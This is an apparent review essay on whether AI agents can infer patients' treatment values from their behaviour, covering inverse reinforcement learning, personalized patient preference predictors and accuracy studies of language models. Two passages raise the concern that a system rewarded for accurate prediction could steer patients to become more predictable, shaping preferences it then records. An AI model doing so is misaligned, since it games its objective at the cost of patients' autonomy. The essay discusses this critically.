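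Suppose an agent is inferring the values of the hypothetical patient with advanced cancer, who had to choose between three more months of life and a lower risk of severe fatigue. The agent thinks she is equally likely to give each month a weight of 0.30 or 0.60, and then sees her choose the treatment with the lower risk of fatigue. Under the usual choice formula, she would do so with probability 0.67 if the weight were 0.30 and 0.45 if it were 0.60. The agent should therefore raise the probability of the lower weight to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.45), or 60 percent. But if her hospital offered only that treatment, she would have taken it whatever her weights were, and the probability should have stayed at 50 percent. An agent that knows which treatment patients received but not which ones they were offered will make this mistake whenever there was only one option.

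Inverse reinforcement learning extends the method to a series of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores results, and a computer learns by trial and error which actions score highest. The inverse method starts with someone's actions and works back to a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed much the same mathematics. Both fields assume that people choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward over time, given what they believe their actions will lead to.

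The method can work well with enough data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers choose routes daily, usually from several options, and soon find out how long the trip took. But a patient may choose a cancer treatment only once, on a doctor's advice, and never learn how the alternative would have gone.

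Inference over time also requires the agent to know what the patient believes and how much she discounts the future. Imagine a woman who thinks a stroke would be 150 times as bad as a year of dizziness. A blood pressure drug would make her dizzy for ten years and then prevent a stroke that she otherwise had a 10 percent chance of having. If she counts every year equally, the drug costs her 10 units of dizziness and saves her 0.10 × 150, or 15, so she should take it. But she may stop for reasons unrelated to how much she fears a stroke:

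- She counts each year 10 percent less than the year before. The dizziness then costs 6.5 units and the avoided stroke is worth only 5.2.
- She believes the drug lowers her risk by 5 percentage points instead of 10. The benefit then looks like 7.5 units against a cost of 10.

An agent that assumed she was patient and well informed would conclude that she considered a stroke less than 100 times as bad as a year of dizziness. It would then underestimate her fear of a stroke in every later decision, even when she knew the facts.

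Most people also need time to learn what suits them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the standard method assumes people already choose nearly as well as they can. They prove that an observer watching someone improve with practice can recover that person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person learns but not under others. A patient with newly diagnosed diabetes is still learning, so her first months of missed doses and abandoned diets may reflect her inexperience more than her values.

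In health care, researchers have mostly applied inverse reinforcement learning to clinicians' decisions, so it recovers the clinicians' objectives rather than the patients'. Even these are hard to infer from a hospital's data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who chooses between two treatments based on the patient's blood pressure. If nobody recorded the blood pressure, the doctor would seem to treat identical patients differently for no reason. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds that the assumption that recorded treatment was close to the best available often fails because of differences in expertise, hospital protocols and variation among patients. An agent working from a patient's file has the same problems, and the file usually omits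 the patient's own reasons too.

### Why conduct alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Better data would solve only some of these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to work out what the person wants. An observer must also make assumptions about how the person turns wants into actions.

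They split the explanation of conduct into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The planner p describes how she acts on it, including any bias, forgetfulness or bad habit. Together they produce her conduct, π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find both p and R. Any R fits any π, because p could be a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the person wants. For example, a patient who takes her tablets every morning may want to stay healthy and be acting sensibly to that end. She may also want nothing and take them out of habit, or want to be ill and plan so badly that she does the opposite of what would make her ill.

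Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe the explanation, and they find that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. The explanation that a patient wants to do exactly what she does is very short once her behavior is known. A realistic explanation is long, because it has to specify how strongly each human bias affects each kind of decision. An explanation in which she wants the reverse of everything and always fails is hardly longer than the realistic one, since it only adds a minus sign to what she wants and another to how she pursues it. In the worst case, an assistant that acts on the wrong explanation could do at least half as much damage as the most harmful assistant possible.

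Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject explanations such as "the patient takes her tablets because she wants to be ill" by relying on shared beliefs about what humans want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs, so a developer has to put them into the system. The usual choice is "noisy rationality", the assumption that people generally pick better options and that their errors are random. The choice formula relies on this assumption, which fails when errors are systematic. If a patient always defers to her doctor or always forgets her evening dose, the system will treat each repetition as further evidence of what she wants.

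Testing an agent on a patient's later behavior won't reveal that it has inferred the wrong values. All explanations that fit her behavior perfectly make the same predictions about it, so the agent could forecast each of her refills correctly and still be wrong about why she collects them. Predicting held-out behavior well is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands a patient's values. The mistake would matter once the agent used those values in a new decision or removed an obstacle that had been affecting her choices.

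Asking patients about their values doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because answering is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people report about their values. Anyone who relies on the answers has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, but that is a modest assumption, and a patient who hears the agent's conclusion can correct it.

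### When choices reflect misinformation or supply

Medical records contain many choices that patients would not have made with better information. An American study cited in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* looked at patients with stable coronary disease who chose to have a narrowed heart artery widened, usually with a stent. Nearly 90 percent believed that this would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. The procedure can relieve chest pain, so an agent that assumed the patients were well informed would infer that they wanted pain relief. Many probably wanted to avoid a heart attack, for which they needed other treatment.

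Randomized trials show how much patients' treatment choices can change when they get help making them. Mulley and colleagues describe a Toronto trial in which 75 percent of patients with stable angina preferred surgery without a decision aid, compared with 58 percent of those who used one. In a British trial of women with heavy menstrual bleeding, 48 percent of the comparison group had surgery, against 38 percent of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences. Mulley and colleagues also report that 40 percent fewer patients with benign prostate disease preferred surgery after learning that it could cause sexual dysfunction.

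These figures can be used to estimate roughly how often patients have surgery they would not want if they were better informed. Randomization should make the two groups of British women alike, so about 10 of every 48 women who had surgery in the comparison group would have avoided it with the aid and the interview. An agent that took each operation as an informed choice would have been wrong about at least 21 percent of them. The same calculation for the angina patients' preferences gives 23 percent. Both are minimums because they reflect only the net change, and some patients may have moved toward surgery while more moved away from it.

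The British women's treatment may have changed because of the interview rather than the information, since their trial appears to be the one described earlier, with 894 women, in which the interview made the difference. If so, the women's usual choices failed to reflect their values even when they knew the facts, and correcting an agent's assumptions about what patients know would not have been enough for it to infer those values. The examples also come from an article written to show that the problem is serious, and two of its three authors had financial ties to organizations that produce decision aids. For other conditions, better information might lead more patients to choose treatment.

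Where patients live also affects which treatments they get. Rates of artery widening across England varied tenfold, from just over 10 to just under 100 procedures per 100,000 people a year. If informed patients everywhere would want 10, about nine of every ten procedures in the busiest area went to people who would not have chosen them if informed. If informed patients everywhere would want 100, about nine of every ten people who wanted the procedure in the quietest area went without it, and an agent would find no sign of their preference in the record. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and some of the variation may reflect differences in illness. But an agent that ignored local supply would attribute much of the variation to patients' values.

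Regional variation extends beyond one procedure. Mulley and colleagues report that patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, used about three times as much health care per person in Miami as in Minneapolis. In Britain, local spending per person on cancer and on circulatory disease varied two- to threefold. An agent trained on records from Miami would start with a different baseline for a normal patient than one trained on records from Minneapolis.

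### Learning from a patient's digital footprint

The most ambitious plan for inferring values from behavior is a version of the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, that learns from a patient's writing and online activity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* for patients who can no longer make decisions and left no instructions. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

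The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's choice from a survey of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this would treat her as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues later proposed fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, in this case text by or about the patient. The training data could include her emails, blog posts, social media activity, medical records, conversations with her doctors, purchases and browsing history. Developers could give her medical records more influence by training the model on them more times. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she would feel about both.

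Earp and colleagues also describe versions of the P4 that would learn from a patient's answers to treatment questions, from discrete choice experiments or from relatives' answers, rather than from behavior. These versions ask people explicitly, so a good result for one of them would not show that emails or purchases reveal treatment values.

The case for inferring treatment values from a patient's digital footprint rests mainly on analogy. Earp and colleagues cite studies in which language models predicted people's film ratings and their answers to new survey questions, but concede that going from films to decisions about life and death is "no small leap". As of 2024, they knew of no attempt to infer treatment preferences with a language model, apart from a few informal experiments of their own.

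### Predicting what she would say or finding what she said

Sharadin argues in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that being good at predicting text is no reason to expect a model to be good at predicting preferences. Climate models, for example, are also built to predict, but they can't predict which treatment a patient wants. He adds that small changes in the wording of a question can change a language model's answer, so a doctor would not know which answer was the real prediction. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, published in 2024, Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model might use the patient's favorite phrases while repeating the majority view from its original training.

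Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, treat these as engineering problems to settle by experiment. Developers can test many wordings and combine the answers, and they can adjust how strongly the patient's own text affects the model. They also note that people are sensitive to wording too. These replies make a P4 more plausible, but they don't show that the footprint contains the necessary information.

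Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read it for themselves. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's text, and nobody will be able to tell from its answer. Fine-tuning also discards context, such as when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking.

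Marchegiani imagines a patient, Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralyzed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often expressed that view herself. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to predict that Alice would want life support, simply because the older view appears more often. Giving private messages extra weight would not help, because Alice wrote privately to both her family and her friend at around the same time.

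Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find passages that bear on the decision, sort them for and against, and show each one word for word with its date, its source and a link to the original. The family and doctors would then judge what the passages meant. She acknowledges that this exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the people the patient wrote to than a prediction would.

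Retrieval is easier to check than a fine-tuned model, but it still involves inference. In Marchegiani's sample results, the tool counts Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she might accept it. Neither conclusion follows from the evidence. Someone can, for example, want every effort made to save her life and still want to donate her organs if it fails. A family reading the two lists might not notice that the tool interpreted the evidence when it sorted it.

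The choice between "unhelpful" and "unnecessary" also leaves out pieces of evidence that are weak alone but useful together. For example, a patient may never have mentioned life support, but may have turned down three invasive procedures and moved house to avoid depending on her children. A model might combine such facts better than a tired relative could. Marchegiani accepts that the accuracy of a P4 without direct evidence is an empirical question, and suggests comparing it with both her retriever and relatives. Much of her criticism applies specifically to fine-tuning, whereas an agent that reads the original messages when needed would keep their dates and recipients.

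Critics question how reliable the messages are, because people often present an edited version of their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that patients may also give socially acceptable answers when they plan their care with a doctor. Both points are fair, but they make the inference harder, since the agent would have to determine whether each patient is more honest online or in person.

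Sharadin's moral objection matters more for everyday agents than for the P4. A system rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its score by making people easier to predict, as video recommendation systems may do. An agent that books a patient's care for years has far more chances to change what she wants than a P4 consulted after she loses consciousness. If the agent always offers the nearest clinic first, she will probably go there, and the agent may then record a preference for short journeys that it helped to create.

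### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that even a perfect P4 would not respect an unconscious patient's autonomy, because giving someone the right treatment is not the same as letting her decide. He thinks the tool could still be worthwhile if it honored her identity or eased the burden on her family. He also worries that a looser idea of autonomy would spread to patients who can still decide. If matching a patient's values were enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor could secretly give her a placebo on the grounds that she would have approved.

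In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and depends on what is possible. When a patient can decide, her current choice comes first, and deceiving her would violate it. When she can't, following the values she held earlier respects her more than relying on other people's view of her interests. They add that Annoni's standard would rule out accepted practices, such as renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions without fresh, explicit consent. According to Marchegiani, Annoni still holds that a preference must come from a specific act of self-determination by the patient.

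The patients for whom agents book visits and order refills can still choose for themselves. Neither Annoni's argument nor the reply to it would justify replacing an answer these patients could give with an inferred preference. The comparison with prescription renewals is apt but limited, because a renewal continues something the patient once agreed to, while acting on an inference from her searches may not.

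Earp and colleagues (2026) also argue that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient who would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. Most people would probably agree that this fear should not determine the treatment. But Susan's dread of surgery was also a fear, and it was part of what mattered to her. An agent could not tell from her records whether to respect the fear or discount it. That judgment is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and the patient is best placed to make it.

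### The missing comparison

No study in the P4 debate has inferred treatment values from everyday behavior, such as refills, purchases, searches or messages, and checked them against what the same patients say. Such a study may exist outside this literature, but within it, how accurate these inferences are is unknown. As of 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their own prototype. The encouraging results they cite come from other kinds of data. A team at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews, and *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland.

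No perfect test is possible for patients who have lost the ability to decide, because nobody can ask them what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest testing a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) the way researchers already test relatives, by comparing its predictions with the answers of people who can still decide. Researchers could also follow people who are close to losing capacity, predict their preferences from earlier data, and ask them while they can still answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* calls for separate tests of different kinds of data, since medical records may be far more useful than social media posts.

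An agent for everyday care would be easier to test because its users can answer questions. With patients' consent, researchers could give the agent a year of their refills, appointments and messages, have it predict what matters to each patient, and compare its predictions with what the patients say once they are informed. Researchers could also ask every patient who missed a refill why. Their answers would replace the invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 with measured ones, which an agent could use to decide how much weight to give a missed refill.

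## Testing AI predictions of patients' choices

Researchers have so far tested AI mostly on an easier task than interpreting a patient's refills and messages. They give a model some of a person's answers to structured questions and have it predict the rest. The models have been right about 50 to 80 percent of the time. Much of that variation comes from which questions were asked and whether real people answered them.

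### Resuscitation preferences in a Swiss survey

The largest of these tests on real people is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, led by the physician and ethicist Georg Starke. It used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of people aged 50 and over. It compared predictions with whether each person said they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped.

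Starke and colleagues trained three models: a simple one that used demographic facts, a clinical one that used information a health record would probably contain, and a personalized one that used more information about each participant's preferences. They split the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth and rotated, so that no model was scored on people it had learned from. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

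Other reports on the same survey show that always predicting "yes" to resuscitation would have been right for roughly 59 to 65 percent of people. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reported that 58.6 percent wanted resuscitation, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reported 63.3 percent among couples, and *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reported 65.2 percent. These reports covered different subsets of participants, and the last one weighted its sample to represent the population. The best model was 5 to 12 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "yes".

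If the Swiss answers were about as stable as those of Jabbarian and colleagues' patients, no predictor could be more than about 89 percent accurate. The best model's accuracy would then be between a quarter and two-fifths of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the same answer to that limit.

About 800 participants had partners who took part. The hosts of the medical podcast Code & Cure recalled the partners' accuracy as around 58 percent in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*. That is no better than always predicting "yes", but many partners had said they didn't know, and the figure probably counts those answers as wrong.

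Meier and colleagues found that 27.3 percent of the 667 people in their sample were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation. If 58 percent were right, the other 15 percent had no idea, and partners who gave an answer were right 68 percent of the time. If those with no idea had all said "yes", the share of correct answers would have risen to about 67 percent, and the best model's lead would have shrunk from 13 points to about 3. This estimate is rough because it combines two overlapping samples and a figure quoted from memory. Still, most of the model's advantage seems to come from making predictions in cases where partners said they didn't know.

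Resuscitation was a good question to use because people disagreed about it. The survey also asked whether they would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to recover their mental capacity. Among the couples in Meier and colleagues' study, 94.6 percent of people would forgo it, but only 81.3 percent correctly predicted their partner's answer. A program with no information about individuals could have beaten the partners by 13 points by predicting "forgo" for everyone.

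An accuracy of 70.6 percent also doesn't show which people's choices the model predicted incorrectly. Suppose 63 percent of people want resuscitation, and a model is right about 90 percent of them but only 37 percent of those who would refuse. Its overall accuracy would be about 70 percent, even though it was wrong about most of the people who would refuse. A model that was right about 71 percent of both groups would have nearly the same accuracy but be far more useful to a doctor deciding whether to withhold resuscitation.

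#### What the personal information added

According to Code & Cure, the personalized model used participants' ratings of how important it was to them not to be a burden or die alone, along with measures of loneliness, openness and how often they prayed. The hosts recalled an accuracy above 60 percent for the demographic model and above 70 percent for the personalized one, so the extra information may have improved accuracy by as much as 10 points. They also reported that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors. A model that relies mainly on such facts can still gain some accuracy from knowing a person's values, but less than it gains from demographics.

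That information has to be collected with a questionnaire. Anyone willing to rate the importance of not dying alone could also answer the question about resuscitation in the same sitting, as the survey's participants did. A patient who is already unconscious and never filled in a form would have no ratings either. A hospital could more easily use the simple and clinical models, but their predictions are less specific to the individual.

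Most participants who gave the reference answers were misinformed about resuscitation. Asked how likely a 70-year-old was to survive a cardiac arrest outside a hospital and go home, only 9.3 percent correctly chose the lowest range, 0 to 25 percent. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that this group was 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for differences in health and background. Better information might not change people's choices by that much, because people who know the odds may differ in other ways. But even a model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would probably misjudge what some patients would want if they knew the odds.

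### Synthetic patients

Two of the best-known tests of language models took their reference answers from synthetic patients rather than from real patients' choices. A synthetic patient is a set of answers that a computer generates from the results of a real survey.

One way to create imaginary patients starts with a discrete choice experiment. Researchers fit a model to its data to estimate the average weight people give each feature and how much the weights vary between people. For each imaginary patient, a computer draws a random set of weights from the model, then picks options with the probabilities that the usual choice formula gives for those weights.

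Randomness in synthetic patients' choices limits how accurate a predictor can be. For the hypothetical cancer patient from the section on asking patients directly, the treatment with less fatigue had a 67 percent chance of being chosen, given her weights. If she were synthetic, the computer would randomly pick the other treatment a third of the time, so even a predictor that knew her weights exactly would be right only 67 percent of the time on that question. On an easier question, with a difference of 3 in utility instead of 0.7, it would be right 95 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the highest expected accuracy would be 81 percent.

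Researchers have to estimate this limit for real patients by asking them the same questions twice, but they can calculate it for synthetic patients because they wrote the rule that produces the choices. Synthetic patients are therefore useful for testing whether an AI can work out a patient's weights under ideal conditions, and how many choices it needs to do so.

Tests on synthetic patients can't show that real patients choose the same way. Synthetic patients never misread a percentage, get tired, defer to their doctors or care about something missing from the list of features. Generating a million of them would shrink the margin of error almost to nothing but add no evidence about real people, because the number of patients who answered the original survey would stay the same.

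#### GPT-4 and cancer treatment

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, each offering two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost to the patient.

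GPT-4 predicted 20 of a patient's choices from the other 28 and was right 70.5 percent of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7). When the researchers picked the 28 choices at random for each run, accuracy was almost the same, at 69.9 percent, but varied more. In a separate experiment on how many choices the model needed, it was right 53 percent of the time after 5 choices, hardly better than chance, and 64 percent after 10. Adding more choices made little difference. That plateau is hard to reconcile with the 70.5 percent from 28 choices, so it is better not to combine the two experiments into one learning curve.

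GPT-4 also did better when the difference between the two treatments was more obvious. Any competent predictor should do the same, because synthetic patients choose more consistently when one option is clearly better for them. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower the overall score by changing the mix of easy and hard questions.

Cheng and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, who are right about 68 percent of the time. The numbers are close, but the surrogates were predicting real people's answers about staying alive, usually without 28 earlier answers to draw on. It would be better to compare GPT-4 with an ordinary choice model fitted to the same 28 choices. If that model scored 75 percent, GPT-4 would have missed some of the information in the choices, whereas a score of 70 would mean it had used nearly all of it.

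#### Choosing between kidneys

The same team's later study addresses a serious gap in the first study. It describes earlier work, apparently including the cancer study, as predicting average choices from data in which patients had similar preferences. If everyone weighs survival and cost similarly, a predictor can succeed without distinguishing between patients.

In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave each of 605 synthetic patients different preference weights, drawn from a model of real patients' decisions about accepting a kidney transplant. The original survey also had 605 patients. Each synthetic patient made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 predicted one held-out choice per patient.

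| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | GPT-4's average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0 to 78.8 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7 to 81.3 | About 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7 to 83.0 | About 79 |

A single choice between two kidneys gives little information about how someone weighs three features, so most of the 75.5 percent accuracy in the first row probably came from preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Going from one choice to five added 4.5 points, or about 27 more correct predictions among 605 patients. To measure how much GPT-4 learned about individuals, researchers would need its score with no earlier choices, or the score of a model that gave every patient the average weights.

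GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy, but this doesn't show whether it was more confident when it predicted a patient's choice correctly.

At first, GPT-4 sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question, so Cheng and colleagues revised the prompt until this stopped. They therefore warn that performance can depend on how the prompt is written. If they revised the prompt using the same patients on whom they then scored the model, the final figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

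### A P4 compared with relatives

A small study by Thiha and colleagues (August 2026) trained a P4 agent on medical dilemmas and compared it with relatives, who would normally speak for a patient, in 12 patient-relative pairs. The agent predicted patients' choices correctly 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.0 percent for relatives alone and 61.7 percent for relatives who had the agent's help.

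The three percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would be five predictions per pair. If so, the relatives got only four more right with the agent's help, but would have got 16 more right by following it every time. They may have distrusted the agent or preferred their own knowledge of the patient. Whatever the reason, a hospital couldn't expect families to become as accurate as the agent merely by showing it to them.

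Twelve pairs are too few to establish how large the agent's advantage is. Answers from the same patient tend to be correlated, so a few unusual families could change the result substantially. The relatives were also less accurate than the 68 percent typical of earlier studies, perhaps because the questions were harder. If the training dilemmas resembled the test questions, the agent also had preparation that the relatives lacked. A fairer comparison would let relatives read the patient's answers to those dilemmas before making their predictions.

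### Learning one person's views on organ allocation

Two studies of organ allocation cast doubt on whether a language model is the right tool for learning from someone's choices. Participants judged how to distribute organs among other people, not which treatment they would choose for themselves. The learning problem is still similar, because the task is to predict a person's next choices from their earlier ones.

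In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as age, drinking and number of dependents. Eight language models predicted 20 of each person's decisions, first without examples and then after seeing the other 20.

The examples barely helped. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 64 percent without them and from 51 to 64 percent with them. Four models improved and four got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, about 6 points, and DeepSeek-V3 lost nearly as much.

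Dickerson and colleagues then fitted two conventional models to the same 20 examples, separately for each person. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions, was right 76.6 percent of the time, and a small neural network reached 82.4 percent. The examples therefore contained plenty of information about each person that the language models failed to use. When a third answer allowed for indecision, every method did worse, but the neural network still scored 76 percent, compared with 54 percent for the best language model.

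Part of the explanation may be that the language models had strong preferences of their own. In another experiment with 14 fixed pairs of patients, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the language models' answers. Some models' preferences also differed from people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favored patients with fewer dependents, while most people favored those with more. A model with such strong preferences will tend to mispredict the choices of people who hold minority views, even when it is given their earlier choices.

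These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's improvement on synthetic cancer patients, but a difference between the tasks could explain this. Nearly everyone prefers longer survival and lower costs, so a language model can start from that assumption and only has to learn how much each matters to a patient. In the allocation task, people disagree about whether dependents or drinking should count at all, so a model has to drop its own assumptions before it can learn theirs. Among treatment decisions, choosing between two drugs with different side effects resembles the cancer task, while deciding whether to accept life support may be closer to the allocation task.

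#### Heart transplants and a 2026 model

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Their 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, compared pairs of possible results of a national heart transplant system. Each result was described by six figures, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. Participants chose one result or said the two were too close to call.

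The method resembles the adaptive questionnaires used with individual patients. It begins with every possible set of weights on the six figures. Each answer rules out the sets that would have led to a different choice, and the next question is chosen to rule out as many of the remaining sets as possible. Participants needed about 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The computer then used each person's final set of weights to predict their answers to 10 new questions.

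The predictor was right 75.8 percent of the time, or 80.0 percent without the questions that participants had called too close. Its accuracy rises to 91.2 percent if predictions that favored the wrong result by only a small margin count as correct. That score is reasonable for designing a transplant policy, where a near tie does little harm, but it shouldn't be compared with another predictor's score that doesn't count near misses as correct.

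Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these participants' choices and explanations.

| Predictor | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with choices and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, also given the person's fitted weights | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Fitted weights alone | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

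The fitted weights did best when used alone. A third arrangement, which used the language model only when the weights gave no clear answer, didn't beat them. The written explanations can mention things that six numbers leave out, but any benefit to the language model was too small for it to match the weights.

With 13 people there were only 130 predictions, so the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is four correct predictions. Mistral 7B, with just seven billion parameters, also outscored GPT-5.4 mini, which may be luck. The gap between the fitted weights and GPT-6 Luna working unaided is more substantial, at 12 correct predictions, but still comes from very few people. The results exclude participants who gave up partway, typically after about eight questions, and those who stayed may have had unusually clear views.

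A language model is well suited to asking the questions and explaining the options, but once it has 20 or more of a patient's choices, it should probably fit a small statistical model to them instead of relying on its own inference. An agent that can run code could do this in seconds, though it is hard to get 20 choices from someone who is ill.

### The results side by side

| Study | Information given to the AI | Answer to predict | Sample | AI accuracy | Comparison |
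|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Survey answers about background, health and values | Wants resuscitation or not | 1,811 people | Up to 70.6% | Partners about 58%; always "yes" 59 to 65% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 28 earlier choices | Choice between two treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% | Coin toss 50% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer, separate experiment | 5 or 10 earlier choices | Choice between two treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 53% from 5; 64% from 10 | Coin toss 50% |
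| Cheng and colleagues, kidney | 1 or 5 earlier choices | Choice between two kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 75.5% from 1; 80.0% from 5 | Coin toss 50% |
| Thiha and colleagues | Training on medical dilemmas | Patient's choice in a dilemma | 12 patient-relative pairs | 81.7% | Relatives 55.0%; relatives with AI help 61.7% |
| Dickerson and colleagues | 20 earlier judgments | Who should get a kidney | 132 people | 51 to 64% | Small network 82.4%; decision tree 76.6% |
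| Zilberstein and colleagues | About 40 comparisons, with explanations | Preferred results of a transplant system | 13 people | 64.6 to 73.1% | Fitted weights 82.3% |

The accuracy column can't be used to rank the systems, because the questions and synthetic patients differed between tests. GPT-4, for example, scored 53 percent in one test and 80 percent in another, both times from five earlier choices. A coin toss is also a weak comparison for the two studies by Cheng and colleagues, because one option may have been more popular than the other in many of the questions.

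Only the Swiss survey and the test by Thiha and colleagues involved predicting real people's preferences about their own treatment, and both used hypothetical situations. Thiha and colleagues had the more impressive result, but it came from only 12 pairs, while the Swiss survey had a large sample and a modest result.

### Survey answers and older models

Nearly all the information in these tests came from people answering questions. The Swiss survey came closest to capturing everyday behavior, recording whether participants smoked and whether they had been vaccinated or screened for colon cancer, but it relied largely on self-reports. An earlier machine-learning study, *Prediction of patient choice tendency in medical decision-making*, also used a questionnaire, and its sample was too small for some of the algorithms to perform well. None of these accuracy figures can be applied to an agent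 that infers treatment values from missed refills, searches or messages.

The models' age also matters. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the newest models in the kidney allocation study date from 2025. Current models follow long instructions far more reliably, so they would probably make fewer errors like predicting the answer to the wrong question. They may also be better at learning from a patient's choices, but GPT-6 Luna's results are only slight evidence on that point, and the heart transplant study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether other recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, change their advice when patients state their values, which is a different skill from predicting a choice.

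If two Swiss participants gave identical answers about their background, health and values but differed on whether they wanted resuscitation, even a stronger model could not use those answers to tell which of them wanted it. Predicting such cases more accurately requires better information about the patient.

No one has shown that these predictors work in patient care either. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital had adopted one for routine use 18 years after they were first proposed. The paper attributes this to the tools' design, which produces a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. The Swiss question fits that description, since it asked people about resuscitation in their current state of health. A doctor treating a severe brain injury needs to know what the patient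 would accept given a particular prognosis, which may change within days. A realistic test would have the AI make a new prediction each time the prognosis changed, and compare it with what people say when they are taken through the same sequence of events.

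## Checking that the recommendation follows the patient's values

An agent could know that Susan dreads surgery, mention it in its advice, and book the surgeon anyway. Its inference about her would still pass a test of prediction accuracy. To find the mistake, someone has to check what the agent would have booked for a patient who wanted surgery.

Researchers have begun to run checks like this on language models. They tell the model a patient's values in plain words, so it doesn't have to infer them, and see whether its recommendation changes.

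### Four models and thirteen statements

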